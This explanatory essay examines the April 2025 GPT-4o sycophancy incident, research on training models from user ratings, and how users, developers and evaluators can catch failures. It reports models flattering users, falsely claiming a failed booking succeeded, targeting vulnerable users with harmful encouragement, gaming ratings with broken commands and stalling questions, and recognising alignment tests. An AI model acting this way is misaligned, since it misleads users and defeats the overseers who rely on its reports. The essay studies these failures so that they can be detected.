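### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

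OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that score well on a set of reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

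OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, as did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release thought this one's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its release process included no test for it. The company gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

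*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a clearer warning. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Either way, the company overrode a warning from people who had tried the model. In the A/B test, users had preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return daily.

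Users complained immediately after the release. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI monitored user feedback and other signals over the weekend, changed the model's background instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

| Stage | What users contributed | Effect |
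|---|---|---|
| Training | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Probably rewarded agreeable answers |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and return visits | Made the update look like an improvement |
| After release | Written complaints and public examples | Helped expose the sycophancy |

The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both relied heavily on what users liked. Written complaints supplied different evidence from ratings, because when someone posts an absurd answer, others can judge it and try to reproduce it.

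Public complaints didn't expose everything. In March, OpenAI's leaders had received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The senders were delighted, but their emails were signs of a failure. Sam Altman, the chief executive, asked colleagues to investigate. Yet in April OpenAI restored the version from late March, even though Altman had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. GPT-4o remained the default until August.

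The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. The cases don't establish how much sycophancy contributed to each crisis, but they show why waiting for complaints is dangerous, since a person who believes a chatbot's delusional claims may see nothing to complain about.

### What OpenAI changed

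In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer, called that explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer account that followed. There, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even subtle changes. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems based on human impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. This last commitment addresses April's mistake most directly, though outsiders can't easily tell whether the company keeps to it.

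To train GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The live result is more reassuring, but if the same grader produced the training reward and the test results, the model may partly have learned to score well with that grader.

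Later that year, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI reports that this reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. The experts brought knowledge that was missing from both the thumbs-up ratings and the earlier tests.

Some users found the safer model cold and objected to it. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) describes a small group campaigning to save GPT-4o, and reports that OpenAI considered some users' preference for its warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Warmth isn't the same as sycophancy, but users' complaints can evidently push a company towards a failure as well as away from one.

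### What happens when models learn from ratings

Developers who rely on user ratings can mistake a worse adviser for a better one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with either a sycophantic AI model or a non-sycophantic one. Compared with the other group, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

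Meta tested such training on real users. Users of its chatbot can give an answer a heart, or "Love" reaction, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these reactions and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions, each on at least a million prompts.

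| Weight on Love reactions | Love reactions in live use | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. When predicted hearts had the highest weight in training, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Across ten earlier chatbot versions, the predicted reactions had correlated at 0.95 with the changes in real ones, but the predictor was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. An offline test and a live test can agree closely because both measure the same preference, so Han and colleagues recommend separate checks for factuality, helpfulness and safety.

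Simulations suggest that training on user feedback can produce failures that both users and developers' standard tests miss. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model's booking tool failed with an error the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users who heard about the error tended to give it bad ratings. In another task, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from hints in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often found the trained models no worse than before. The users were simulated by AI and the situations were designed to tempt the model, so the experiments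 show that such failures can arise but don't establish that they are common in deployed products.

The booking case shows how training on user ratings can raise the correlation between misses. It discourages failures that users notice and leaves, or even rewards, the ones they don't. Suppose a product has 1,000 failures and users notice 500. Training on their ratings removes 400 of those and leaves all 500 that users don't notice. Complaints fall by 80% but failures fall by only 40%, and users become a weaker check on the product because they now miss 83% of the remaining failures, up from 50%.

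A fall in complaints is weaker evidence that a failure was fixed if the model was also trained on those complaints. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, trains its Composer model on users' responses. daily.dev's summary reports 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. It also reports that Composer learned to send broken commands to avoid bad scores, and to postpone edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor's staff found these behaviors, so a developer that looks for them can catch at least some.

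### How much blame ratings deserve

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. For weak training and a single prompt, their result reduces to:

**change in agreement ≈ b × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)**

Here b is the strength of the training and p is the share of answers in which the model already agrees with the user. If p is 30%, b is 0.5 and agreeing earns 0.4 more reward than correcting, agreement rises by about four percentage points. If p is only 1%, the same training adds about 0.2 points. Preference training amplifies an existing tendency and has little effect on a model that almost always corrects the user.

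In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found that much of the tendency develops before preference training. They ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, using versions saved at each stage of training. Before preference training began, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This is good evidence against treating human preferences as the main cause in every model. It doesn't rule out the ratings as a cause in the GPT-4o case, because these models did not learn from ChatGPT's live ratings.

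*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) also found a weak effect in three sets of human preferences. People chose the more agreeable answer more often, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and often where agreement was appropriate. For false moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in one dataset and −2.3 in another, so it matters who rates the answers and what the developer asks them. Adding a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models. A developer that tests its model without such profiles could miss this increase.

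### Other ways the developer shapes what users catch

The developer trains the model that writes both the answer and its explanation, so the same training can make answers worse and explanations more persuasive. In Zhu and colleagues' test, a small model's errors became harder to spot after preference training, which is an example of the second effect.

The developer also decides what users know about the product. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the April update in advance and that its release notes gave too little detail. Fortune (2025) reports that someone known as Pliny compared the model's background instructions before and after the rollback. The earlier version included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and the later one included an instruction to avoid ungrounded flattery. The comparison was useful, but it couldn't reveal the new reward signal, which OpenAI described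 later.

The developer then sorts the reports. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress. A company that does not expect a kind of harm may leave it out of both its tests and its complaint categories. In its account of the April failure, OpenAI did not say how many complaints it received or how staff sorted them, so outsiders can't tell how many earlier warnings the company set aside.

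The goblin episode went better. Users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, which led OpenAI to investigate its verbal habits. OpenAI later compared training outputs with and without the creature words and found that one reward scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of datasets. This fits the argument for two channels, since users noticed the symptom and the developer found the cause. But the habit was easy to see and harmless to admit, unlike a failure that increases use of the product.

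### When AI models do the checking

AI models can draft a user's complaint, filter it and judge whether it is valid. They may also run the developer's tests. If the models share blind spots, these steps are less independent than they look, even when different companies run them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while people's errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. If two AI checkers each missed 40% of failures and their misses were as closely correlated as these errors, about 34% of failures would get past both, not the 16% expected from independent checkers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*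 (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. These results come from forecasts and test questions, so they only suggest what may happen when AI models sort complaints.

AI judges can still be useful. When OpenAI compared its AI fact-checker with human reviewers, the two agreed on 75% of claims, and where they disagreed, the AI tended to find more real errors. But even an accurate judge can add little if it misses the same failures as the model it is judging. Williams and colleagues used AI judges to remove problematic conversations from a model's training data, which helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

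*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) suggests a partial remedy, which is to give an AI reviewer a separate statement of what the code should do. Without one, a reviewer that sees only another model's code has nothing to compare it with. A doctor's report can serve the same purpose for a medical scribe, much as a list of facts helped the AI checkers of clinical notes find omissions. A complaint that the user's AI assistant wrote from the note alone would add no such facts.

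### Adding a third check

A weak but independent check can catch more new failures than a strong one that mostly catches what the other checks already do. At a correlation of 0.5, 32% of failures get past both users and developers. A third check that catches 40% of these leaves 19% of all failures undetected. If the third check relies on similar tests and so catches only a tenth of them, it leaves 29%, no matter how many of the other failures it catches.

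Separate evaluators have no product to sell, but their tests can have the same weaknesses as the developer's. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that in 14% of samples the model showed awareness that its alignment was being tested. Apollo could not rule out that the model behaves better in such tests than in real use. Hiring a second evaluator wouldn't solve that problem if the model recognised those tests too. Ordinary users have an advantage because they see how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

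Outside researchers can choose questions that a company would rather not ask. But Yang and colleagues could trace sycophancy through training only because the developers of the three models they studied had released versions from each stage. They could not have done this with ChatGPT. Their work wasn't fully independent of OpenAI, because they used its models to grade the answers, including GPT-4o for one of the three tests.

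Public registries, including those that FLARE-AI tries to connect, let people other than the developer sort reports, but they can't help with failures that users enjoy or don't notice. Data from deployers can help with those failures if it records what happened afterwards. For example, the University of Michigan's check of Epic's sepsis model compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes, so the result didn't depend on whether doctors liked the alerts or on Epic's own tests. Few users of a general chatbot leave a record of what happened afterwards.

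Cheng and colleagues used an online community's votes as an independent check on personal advice from AI. They took 2,000 posts in which people described a conflict and the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, 11 AI models cleared the writer in 51% of these cases. The voters could be mistaken, and their verdicts mostly reflect American norms, but they judged the writers without seeing the AI's answers, so its flattery could not influence them.
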